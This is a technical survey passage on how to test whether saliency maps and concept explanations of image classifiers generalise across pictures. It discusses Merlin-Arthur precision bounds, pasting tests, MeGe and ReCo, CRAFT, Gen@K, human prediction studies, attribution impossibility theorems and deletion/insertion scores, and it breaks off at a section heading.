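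Another way to avoid seams is to paste nothing and look for pictures that already contain the region. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, define a feature $z$ as a set of pixels with their positions and values. A picture $x$ contains the feature, written $z \subseteq x$, if it has the same values at those positions. If a method $M$ selects the feature $M(y)$ from a picture $y$, and $c$ gives the true class of a picture, the method's average precision is

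$$\Pr(M) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\, P_{x}\big(c(x) = c(y) \;\big|\; M(y) \subseteq x\big) \Big]$$

A feature's precision is the share of pictures containing it that belong to the same class as the picture it came from. If 20 pictures contain a feature taken from a picture of a 4, and 18 of them show a 4, the feature has a precision of 0.9.

Precision is hard to measure directly unless many images share exactly the same pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on precision from a game between three programs called Arthur, Merlin and Morgana. Arthur is a classifier that sees only the selected feature and may answer "don't know". Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the true class, and Morgana selects features that lead Arthur to the wrong one.

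Morgana's role is to prevent encoding. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that sea stands for "boat" and sky for "island", and Arthur would always be right even though neither feature indicates the class. But Morgana can select the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur can avoid such mistakes only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to select features that distinguish the classes.

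Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the share of pictures on which Arthur fails to give the true class with Merlin's feature, and $\varepsilon_s$ the share on which Morgana's feature produces the wrong class, each taken for the worse of two classes. The guarantee is

$$\Pr(M) \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \frac{\kappa}{\alpha B}\,\varepsilon_s}$$

$B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and $\alpha$ measures how successful Morgana is compared with Merlin at finding the features that convince Arthur. If both error rates are 5% and $B$, $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are all 1, the precision is at least 0.90. If $\kappa$ is 10 instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 0.61.

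The factor $\kappa$, called asymmetric feature correlation, covers a case that Morgana can't detect well. For example, suppose one class has one picture of each of six fish and a seventh picture of six fruits. The other class has one picture of each of those fruits and a seventh picture of all six fish. If Arthur takes any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, he is right for 12 of the 14 pictures. Yet each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5. In this example $\kappa$ is 6. Nobody can currently confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is.

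The researchers tested the guarantee on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. These pictures were simple enough that they could find the same feature in other images. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16, all 2s. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close for large features but much too low for very small ones.

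They also used census data to test whether the game prevents a classifier from hiding its reasons. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin communicated the person's sex indirectly by revealing education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, Merlin revealed the person's sex despite the penalty, and when the penalty was higher, accuracy fell to 0.45.

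High precision, like a high EVAL-X score, doesn't prove that a feature caused the classifier's answer, because two features such as the bear and the snow may always appear together. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading correlations in the data can remain in the selected features. Unlike counting existing pictures, pasting can separate the bear from the snow. Exact matches are also very rare in photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the game to encodings of concepts instead of raw pixels, which should make it easier for different pictures to share a feature.

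### Position, scale, context and edges

Pasting a region into another image can change its position as well as its surroundings, and position can determine whether the classifier treats the region as evidence. DeGrave and colleagues found that their saliency maps often highlighted the shoulders in COVID-positive X-rays, where the shoulders tend to appear at the upper border of the image. When they moved the shoulders in a COVID-negative X-ray to the top corners, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. Only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same corners had a larger effect. The saliency map for this X-ray highlighted the shoulders only after the move. Pasting a region at random positions could therefore miss an effect that depends on where the region was in the original.

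The scale of the pasted region can hide its effect. A region that is too small may lose the detail that the classifier relies on, and one that is too large covers the host image. The region's effect can also depend on the rest of the picture. A traffic light counted towards "fly" in pictures of bees, which is no reason to expect the same in pictures of cars. An explanation should therefore specify the kind of host image to which it applies, just as a predictive rule needs a stated range of pictures.

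The edges of a pasted patch can change the classifier's output regardless of what the patch contains. A control patch cancels this effect only if its outline and contrast are similar. Generative editing can avoid visible seams. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) uses a generative model to fill a chosen region with content that pushes the classifier towards another label, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. This tests whether some content in that region can change the label, but not whether the content of a highlighted region would change the label of other images.

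*RoentMod* comes closer to a pasting test. It uses generative editing to add signs of a particular disease to real X-rays without abnormal findings, and measures how the predicted probability of each condition changes. The researchers removed edited images that readers had judged unrealistic or that showed an unintended disease. Without this check, a change in the output could come from something the generator had added by accident.

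Even a clear success in this test doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the region in the original image, which may have contained other regions sufficient for the same classification, as the photograph of the tennis player did. Removing the region from the original and pasting it into other images are separate tests, and Levin and colleagues were right to do both.

If pasting the highlighted region doesn't raise the target class's probability, that result is informative only if the test could have succeeded. One way to check is to paste a complete object of that class at the same size and position. If the object raises the probability and the highlighted region doesn't, the region probably contains little evidence that carries over to these hosts. If neither has an effect, the hosts' own content may outweigh whatever is pasted in.

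None of these studies systematically tests pasting with optimised masks, many host photographs and controls of equal size, though other studies may have done so. Wäldchen and colleagues come closest, because in one version of their digit experiment an optimiser selects the features separately for each picture. But they count existing images that contain the features, and their classifier, Arthur, is trained on masked pictures, unlike an ordinary classifier. Gupta and colleagues optimised masks using random photographs as backgrounds, which hides the rest of the original picture but doesn't test whether the region can compete with another picture's own object.

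Many optimised masks keep pixels only partly, so the researchers would also have to choose a threshold before cutting out a region, then confirm that the region still produces the wanted output on its original picture. Otherwise, a failure to transfer could come from the cutting rather than the explanation.

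## Whether explanations of single images add up to a rule about a concept

Pasting tests move a region from one image into others. It takes less work to explain many images separately and look for what the explanations have in common. If nearly every map for "polar bear" marks snow, the maps together suggest that the classifier labels an image "polar bear" when it detects snow. Anyone can check that rule on new pictures.

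Fong and Vedaldi took this step informally when they followed up the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" picture by looking for spoons in other pictures with that label. But this could only show how common spoons are in the dataset. To show that the classifier had learned the association, they would have had to blur the spoons in those other pictures as well.

In a second, more systematic attempt, they tested the impression that masks for animals marked faces more than feet. They collected 3,558 ImageNet pictures from 76 animal classes, all with visible eyes and feet that annotators had marked, and averaged the mask values in a 5-by-5-pixel window around each mark. A low value in a deletion mask means that the optimiser hid the spot. The average was lower at the eyes than at the feet in every class. The value at the feet was 3.82 times the value at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for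 bison.

The difference is in the same direction in all 76 classes, so it is not due to chance, but part of it may not come from the classifier. The optimisation started from a disc in the centre of the picture, and an animal's head may well be closer to the centre than its feet. Comparing the eyes with other points at the same distance from the centre would have shown how much this matters. The masks were also smooth, so a mask that covers the head covers the eyes whether or not the eyes themselves matter. The safest conclusion is that heads usually matter more than feet, by an amount that varies a lot between species.

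### Comparing maps when the object moves

The eye and foot marks made the comparison possible because they showed which pixels in different pictures correspond. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that comparing two maps pixel by pixel without such marks can go wrong in two ways. For example, a classifier might recognise pandas by the black fur around their eyes. If one panda sits on the left of its picture and another on the right, the two maps don't overlap, although the evidence is the same. Two maps can also mark the same pixels when one picture shows an ear there and the other a bamboo stem.

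Fel and his co-authors avoid the problem by comparing only maps of the same image, made for different networks:

1. Divide the training images at random into $k$ parts, $V_1$ to $V_k$. They used five.
2. Train $k$ networks, where $f_i$ learns from every part except $V_i$.
3. For an image $x$ in $V_i$, compute one map for $f_i$, which has never seen $x$, and one for another network $f_j$, which has.
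4. Measure the distance $\delta$ between the two maps as one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

The distances go into two sets. $S^{=}$ holds those for which both networks classified the image correctly, and $S^{\ne}$ those for which only one did. The measure of generalisability, MeGe, is high when the maps in the first set are similar:

$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|} \sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta \right)^{-1}$$

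The measure of consistency, ReCo, checks whether networks that disagree about the label also have more different maps. For a threshold $\gamma$, let $p_{=}(\gamma)$ be the share of distances up to $\gamma$ that belong to $S^{=}$, and $p_{\ne}(\gamma)$ the share of distances above $\gamma$ that belong to $S^{\ne}$. Then

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\; \big[\, p_{=}(\gamma) + p_{\ne}(\gamma) - 1 \,\big]$$

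If the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when both networks are right, and 0.25, 0.6 and 0.7 when only one is, a threshold of 0.3 gives the highest possible score, $3/4 + 1 - 1 = 0.75$. A score of 1 would mean that one threshold separates the two sets perfectly.

On 50 ImageNet classes, RISE, which estimates each pixel's importance by hiding random parts of the image, scored 0.66 for MeGe and 0.59 for ReCo. Gradient maps scored 0.40 and 0.20. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.36 and 0.02. The MeGe scores below 0.5 don't fit the formula, which cannot give less than 0.5 because the distance never exceeds 1. The published numbers must use another scale, so only comparisons between them are safe.

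The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10, Fel and his co-authors compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. The two kinds were about equally accurate.

| Map | ReCo, ordinary network | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
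| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Adding noise to the weights or training the networks on wrong labels lowered both scores for all the methods. A common faithfulness score hardly changed, which is expected because it is measured relative to the trained network.

The argument that MeGe measures generalisation is indirect. A network that never saw $x$ must have learned its evidence from other images, so if its map matches that of a network trained on $x$, the evidence probably isn't peculiar to $x$. MeGe can therefore detect memorised details, but it doesn't measure transfer between images. If all five networks used snow in half the polar bear pictures and a photographer's watermark in the other half, their maps of each picture would agree perfectly, although no single rule would cover the class. A method that returned the same central blob for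 every picture would also get a perfect MeGe. Fel and his co-authors note that integrated gradients has an advantage because it multiplies the map by the picture, which is the same for both networks.

High agreement between networks can conflict with faithfulness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if bears and snow always appear together, one accurate network may rely mainly on the bear and another mainly on the snow. A ranking that is the same for both networks is wrong for one of them, unless it leaves bear and snow unranked relative to each other. A low MeGe score can therefore mean that the maps correctly show differences between the networks.

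### Interactions that recur across a category

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, did compare different inputs of the same category. They looked at interactions, the extra effect that a group of regions has only when all of them are visible. Let $v(x_T)$ be the classifier's output, such as the log-odds of the true label, when only the regions in $T$ are visible and a baseline value such as the average replaces the rest. The interaction of a group $S$ is

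$$I(S \mid x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

For two patches, the interaction is $v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{none})$. In the three-patch cat classifier it equals $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$, because the patches' contributions add up. If B counted only when A was visible, $v(B)$ would be 0 and the interaction would be 2.

The interactions of all possible groups always add up to the output for the complete input, whatever the function. Li and Zhang therefore worried that interactions might be nothing more than a way of rewriting the output. If a network really uses them, the same ones should recur in many inputs of a category. For each input, they kept the set $\Omega_x$ of interactions that were at least about a tenth as strong as the strongest. They put the $k$ interactions that appeared most often across the category into a dictionary $D_k$ and measured how much of each input's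 set it covered:

$$\rho(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[ \frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|} \right]$$

Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80%. Each interaction also tended to push the output in the same direction, with over 80% of its strong appearances agreeing on average (the lowest possible value is 50%). Separately trained networks shared between half and 95% of their strong interactions, compared with under 5% for randomly chosen groups. The strongest interactions were shared most often.

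The coverage is less striking given how few groups were possible. Li and Zhang divided 3D models of motorbikes into 8 to 10 parts, which gives 256 to 1,024 possible groups. A dictionary of 100 groups therefore holds 10 to 39% of them, whatever the data. They also don't mention testing the dictionary on inputs not used to build it. Better evidence comes from networks they trained on Wi-Fi signal data with some labels scrambled. Dictionaries of the same size covered much less for these networks, as one would expect if the networks had memorised individual examples.

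The main limit for photographs is that an interaction is a set of numbered inputs, so it can recur only if each number refers to the same thing every time. This is true of Wi-Fi signals and of motorbikes with labelled wheels and lights, and roughly true of handwritten digits and of birds cropped to their bounding boxes. When the object can be anywhere in a photograph, the same number could refer to an ear in one picture and to grass in the next.

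A network that follows a strong rule can also show few interactions between image regions. Li and Zhang recoloured a set of bird pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks could then solve the task by colour, and interactions between several regions became weak. A polar bear classifier that adds up evidence from each snowy patch separately would show similarly weak interactions.

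### Averaging maps over named parts

Another way to align different pictures is by name. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation network to outline parts such as "eyes" and "tail" in each picture. They then average the saliency map $A$ within each part:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{u} M_i(u)\, A(u)$$

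where $M_i(u)$ is 1 if pixel $u$ belongs to part $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. The list of averages for one picture is a segment attribution table. Hinns and Martens rank the parts by the size of their averages in each picture, and then average the ranks over all the pictures.

With a standard network and 100 pictures of Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first of twelve parts (average rank 2.3), followed by the nose (3.2) and the ears (3.7). For fire trucks, the wheels ranked first. For zebras, the ears ranked first and the stripes only eighth. The stripes' low rank may partly reflect the averaging, since stripes cover most of the animal and a few very bright spots hardly raise the average of a large area.

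The segmentation affects the ranks too. By default, a part that the segmentation network doesn't find in a picture ranks below all the parts it does find. The network found teeth in only 26 of the 100 Chihuahua pictures. In those 26, the teeth had an average rank of 2.7, almost as good as the eyes', but over all 100 their average rank was 7.8. Hinns and Martens therefore report both figures.

To test whether the tables can reveal a rare cue, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a text watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They then made the tables using only test pictures with the watermark.

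| Zebra training pictures with watermark | Average rank of the watermark | Place among twelve parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 | 11th |
| 10% | 9.7 | 12th |
| 15% | 5.0 | 2nd |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1st |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1st |

At 25%, adding the watermark to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so the tables revealed the cue well before it affected accuracy much. Averaging the maps by position would probably have missed the watermark because it appeared in different corners.

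However, "watermark" was on the list of parts because the researchers knew it was there. For the Chihuahuas and zebras, they asked ChatGPT to suggest twelve characteristic parts and then edited the list. Every entry was a part of the animal. A table made this way for the polar bear classifier would rank the bear's ears and paws but omit snow. Hinns and Martens did include backgrounds for a dataset of human actions, and the person came first in only one of six tables.

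*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) uses a similar average to choose which parts to train a classifier to focus on. It measures how much of each part the Grad-CAM map covers, averages this over the class's pictures, and keeps the parts whose average is above a threshold. A map that is bright everywhere would cover every part completely, so the scores need to be compared between parts, as Hinns and Martens do with ranks.

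### Letting the classifier's activations form the groups

Concept methods don't need a list of names. They group regions from different pictures that produce similar activations inside the network. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from many pictures that the classifier assigns to the same class:

1. Cut the pictures into small crops.
2. Run each crop through the network up to a late layer, and stack the resulting lists of activations as the rows of a matrix $A$.
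3. Approximate $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries.
4. Vary the amount of each concept, let the remaining layers recompute the output, and measure how much of the variation in the output is due to that concept.
5. Trace each important concept back to the pixels of a particular picture.

The third step solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \lVert A - U W \rVert^2$$

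Each row of $W$ is a concept, a pattern of activations that many crops share. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop, such as 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second. A person interprets a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

In the main example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were what the researchers call "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear while shovelling snow. A heatmap of the astronaut could show only that the legs and the ground mattered, while the crops from other pictures show what the network treated them as.

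*Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis by Fel (2024), describes concept methods in general as having these two stages, finding a dictionary of patterns and then estimating the importance of each. The second stage applies saliency methods to concepts instead of pixels, so the choice of what replaces a removed concept affects the result here too. The factorisation has to describe all the crops with the same few patterns, so it is expected that a concept appears in many pictures. The evidence that the network uses a pattern comes from the fourth step. The name "ski pants" is a person's interpretation of some crops, and pasting different kinds of trousers into other pictures could test it.

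### Generalizability@K

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, May 2026) directly measures whether explanations found in one set of pictures reappear in another. The method starts from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, turns each word into a direction in its internal space, and a linear map connects that space to a late layer of the classifier. The method erases a concept by changing the classifier's activations so that they no longer point in the concept's direction.

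For each picture, the method searches for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all the others are erased, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes it. These correspond to sufficient and destroying regions. For one picture of a deer, "forest" alone was sufficient. To save time, the search assumes that restoring a concept never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The paper offers evidence that this holds in the networks it studies, although the corresponding assumption fails for pixels.

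They then take the pictures that show one behaviour, such as all the cars that a network classifies correctly, and split them at random into two halves. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ count how often each explanation occurs in the two halves, then

$$\text{Gen@}K = \frac{|\operatorname{Top}_K(h_1) \cap \operatorname{Top}_K(h_2)|}{|\operatorname{Top}_K(h_1) \cup \operatorname{Top}_K(h_2)|}$$

where $\operatorname{Top}_K$ is the set of the $K$ most frequent explanations. If the halves share four of their top five, the score is $4/6 = 0.67$, and if they share three, it is $3/7 = 0.43$. Canizales and her co-authors tested values of $K$ from 1 to 5 and found that the most frequent explanations stayed stable in most cases. In the four behaviours that they discuss in detail, five explanations were enough to cover every picture with at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts covered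 more pictures than longer ones.

The coverage is easier to achieve because each picture has so many explanations. With one combination of methods, a picture of a car had on average about 1,600 minimal sets whose erasure changed the label, which helps explain why some were common to many cars.

An explanation can also recur across pictures without making sense. For satellite pictures of farmland that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, two of the five explanations that covered the most pictures were the single words "fairy" and "coal". Either the words don't match the directions that the method assigns to them, or the edited activations are unlike anything the classifier normally receives, a problem that artefacts also cause in masked pictures. Splitting the set of pictures randomly in half can't expose such errors, because they affect both halves in the same way.

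More importantly, all the pictures in a split already show the behaviour being explained. Even if "forest" is sufficient in both halves of the deer pictures, most pictures with forests may still get some other label, and a predictive rule has to be right about those too. Canizales and her co-authors did pool several behaviours and found that each explanation then covered a smaller share of the pictures. This is to be expected, since a concept that leads the classifier to "deer" will rarely preserve the answer "ship".

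### Whether people can predict the classifier

If an explanation is a rule that predicts the classifier's outputs, people who have seen explanations of some images should be better at predicting its outputs on others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 online participants, about 720 of whom remained after screening.

Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five pictures with the classifier's prediction and, depending on their group, a saliency map. They then saw seven new pictures without maps and guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. Leaving out the maps at this stage matters because a map can reveal the label by itself, as encoding does. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training pictures is

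$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{guess matches the classifier, with maps in training})}{P(\text{guess matches the classifier, without maps})}$$

One control group saw maps from a method that marks eye-catching areas without using the classifier. The first of three tasks used wolves and huskies with a classifier that relied on the background, the second used two families of leaves that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ResNet-50 often confuses. For the wolves and the foxes, the classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. The table gives the share of correct guesses after the third round.

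| Map shown in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Control, ignores the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion (hiding one patch at a time) | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

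Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave people a statistically significant advantage on the wolves and huskies, as did gradient maps, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaves. No method helped significantly with the foxes. Methods with better deletion scores did not help people more, and if anything helped slightly less.

The wolf result is strong evidence that people can learn a general rule from maps of single pictures, at least when the rule is about location. Someone who sees snow highlighted in several maps can guess that the classifier relies on the background. For the foxes, a map may mark the ears in both species without showing whether their length, shape or colour matters. Colin and her co-authors found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike, and concluded that maps lack information about what the classifier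 detects in a region. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in the classifier, the difficulty and what participants already knew.

Fel and colleagues designed CRAFT to supply this information, and they report a significant improvement on two of the same three tasks. The structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues had helped students even more, but only with partly hidden versions of the explained picture, so the students didn't have to apply a rule to new pictures. Colin and colleagues did not test any optimised masks, so we don't know whether such masks would do better than occlusion, the most similar method they tested.

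### A limit on what some attributions can predict

For some saliency methods there is a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. One is that the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

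$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

They call this completeness, though Gupta and colleagues use the word in a different sense. The other property is linearity. If the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.

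Suppose someone wants to know from the scores which of two behaviours a classifier shows when one feature changes slightly, for example whether its output rises or stays the same. Let the sensitivity be the probability of correctly detecting the first behaviour, and the specificity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable classifier. The theorem says that for any way of deciding from the scores alone,

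$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves the same, with 0.5 for each. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the small range in question, and that the classifier can be any of a rich class of functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

An image with a single pixel of brightness 0.5, compared with a black baseline, shows why. One classifier gives a score of 3 for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and 2 for black. Another gives a score that rises steadily from 2 at 0.4 to 4 at 0.6, and also gives 2 for black. Both give this image a score of 3, so any method with the first property assigns the pixel $3 - 2 = 1$ in both cases. The plain gradient would distinguish the classifiers, because small changes to the pixel have a large effect on the second score but none on the first.

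This is a worst case over many possible classifiers, and training might avoid such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on eight datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods such as gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images every method tested was close to guessing. The image result is weak evidence about regions, though, because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel hardly affects a real classifier's output.

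The theorem does not cover optimised masks, because they have neither property. In the three-patch example, the log-odds of "cat" are 3 with everything visible and 0 with everything hidden. A method with both properties would have to assign scores of 2, 2 and $-1$ to patches A, B and C, whereas a mask that keeps only A assigns them 1, 0 and 0.

A mask isn't a better guide to other images just because the theorem doesn't cover it. The optimisation uses only the classifier's outputs on masked copies of one picture. Two classifiers that give identical outputs on all those copies will get the same mask, even if one recognises snow in any photograph and the other only in this one.

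Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, though one run on the masked picture is enough to check whether hiding a region removes the prediction. For a question about a concept, such as whether snow makes the classifier predict "polar bear", their advice means adding and removing snow in many pictures, with and without bears, and counting how often the prediction changes.

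## Deletion, insertion and retraining tests

Most papers that propose a saliency method support it with a deletion score and an insertion score. Both measure how the classifier's output changes as pixels are hidden or restored in the order the map ranks them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed them as an alternative to comparing maps with human outlines. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (November 2026) still reports both, although it calls them imperfect because the classifier was not trained on pictures with hidden pixels.

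### The two curves

The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original picture and record the probability of the label it predicts.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 1%, and record the probability again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

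A low area is good because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, one restores the pixels to a blank or blurred picture, again starting with the highest-ranked, so a high area is good.

Suppose a picture has only four blocks, and two maps rank them differently. These are the probabilities as the blocks disappear:

| Blocks removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
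| First map's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Second map's order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

Each block covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and the curve's average height over that quarter is the mean of its values at the two ends. For the first map, these heights are 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.30. Some papers instead average the four probabilities recorded after the removals, which gives 0.20 for the first map and 0.475 for the second. With hundreds of steps, the two conventions give almost the same result.

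Reversing the deletion curve doesn't give the insertion curve, because the two tests have no partly hidden pictures in common. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, deletion shows blocks 2 to 4, then 3 and 4, then only 4. Insertion shows block 1, then 1 and 2, then 1 to 3. A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Deletion rewards maps whose top pixels form a destroying region, while insertion rewards maps whose top pixels form a sufficient one.

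Petsiuk and colleagues also used a different replacement for each score. For insertion, they started from a blurred picture, because the shape of a region restored on a flat canvas could itself affect the classifier's answer. An oval region, for example, might make it answer "balloon". For deletion, they used a flat colour, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained. The replacement can change which method ranks higher, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement was used.

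### Grading a mask on its own objective

An optimiser produces a preservation mask by searching for pixels that keep a label's probability high on masked copies of a picture. The insertion score measures that probability on masked copies of the same picture. The test is therefore circular, and a good score may show only that the optimiser worked.

Zhang and McMillan optimised their nested masks directly for the insertion curve. The table gives average scores for ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures.

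| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.065 | 0.154 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.117 | 0.395 |
| RISE | 0.125 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.139 | 0.563 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.149 | 0.516 |
| Masks optimised for insertion | 0.207 | 0.849 |

The optimised masks have by far the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. The optimisation also achieved 93 to 100% of the requested labels on black images across the networks tested. Zhang and McMillan filled the hidden pixels with random solid colours during optimisation but used black for the test, so a modest change of replacement doesn't remove the circularity.

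Two methods from 2026 make the connection between objective and score explicit. In July, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, improved a greedy search over 64 regions of a picture. The greedy search adds whichever region raises the label's probability most, and repeats until it has ranked them all. It can miss regions that are useful only in combination. Their method, TRACE, therefore begins with whole sets:

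1. Draw many random sets of exactly $k$ regions.
2. Show the classifier only the regions in each set, and record the label's probability.
3. Keep the sets with the highest probabilities, and make their regions more likely in the next draw.
4. After several rounds, take the best set found and let the greedy search rank the remaining regions.

For correctly classified images, this raised the insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 on a large transformer, with slightly fewer runs of the network. On ResNet-101, the gain was smaller, from 0.841 to 0.848, and the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. On another convolutional network, the insertion score improved from 0.668 to 0.685, but the deletion score worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

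Gu and colleagues present these results as a new state of the art in faithful attribution. But TRACE maximises the probability with only the chosen regions visible, which is the height of the insertion curve at one point, so a better search should produce higher insertion scores. The deletion score is a more independent check, and it got worse on both of these networks. Still, searching over only 64 regions leaves much less room to create artefacts than optimising a mask with a value for every pixel.

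In April, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a masker on both scores at once, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{deletion score} - \text{insertion score}$$

Deletion and insertion scores are hard to optimise with gradient descent because they depend only on the order of the pixels. A small change to the map usually leaves that order unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and when two pixels swap places the score jumps. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a soft one. A region might be ranked 80% first and 20% second, and a mask for the top region then hides 80% of it. These percentages change smoothly with the map, so gradient descent can train the masker.

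During training, they also guarded against artefacts by ranking the cells of a coarse grid rather than single pixels, varying the grid's size and position at random, and penalising isolated bright spots. The table shows the results for a vision transformer on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per picture |
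|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| MDA, which optimises the scores for each picture separately | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS, which removes sets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |
| Trained masker | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| Trained masker, three more steps on the test picture | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.55 |

Without the extra steps, the masker matched MDA's insertion score in about a thousandth of the time. Since it learned from many pictures, its scores can't come from quirks of the test picture. In the last row, however, the method optimises the two scores on the same picture it is graded on. The three extra steps may have found more of the evidence, or they may have found weaknesses of the network on that picture, and the scores alone don't show which. Testing masks for labels to which the classifier assigns low probability, as in the soundness test, would help to distinguish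 these two explanations.

Schinagl and colleagues also point to how closely their maps follow the outlines of objects. Their masker processes each image with DINOv3, a separate network that stays fixed during training, so some of this close fit may come from DINOv3 rather than the classifier. They describe deletion and insertion as proxies with known shortcomings, and report that their method also compares favourably on other measures.

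Optimising a map for a score can be reasonable. A map with a very high insertion score shows the order in which to reveal the parts of a particular picture, on a particular background, so that the model's class probability rises fastest. Anyone can check this by running the classifier again. Such a map would be the right one for a system that had to classify pictures from a tenth of their pixels.

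The defence fails if someone reads the map as an explanation of the original prediction, because the same optimisation also succeeds on a black image, which contains no evidence. The score also can't show which of two methods is more faithful if only one was optimised for that score. That comparison requires a test that wasn't used to make either map.

### Removing pixels and retraining the classifier

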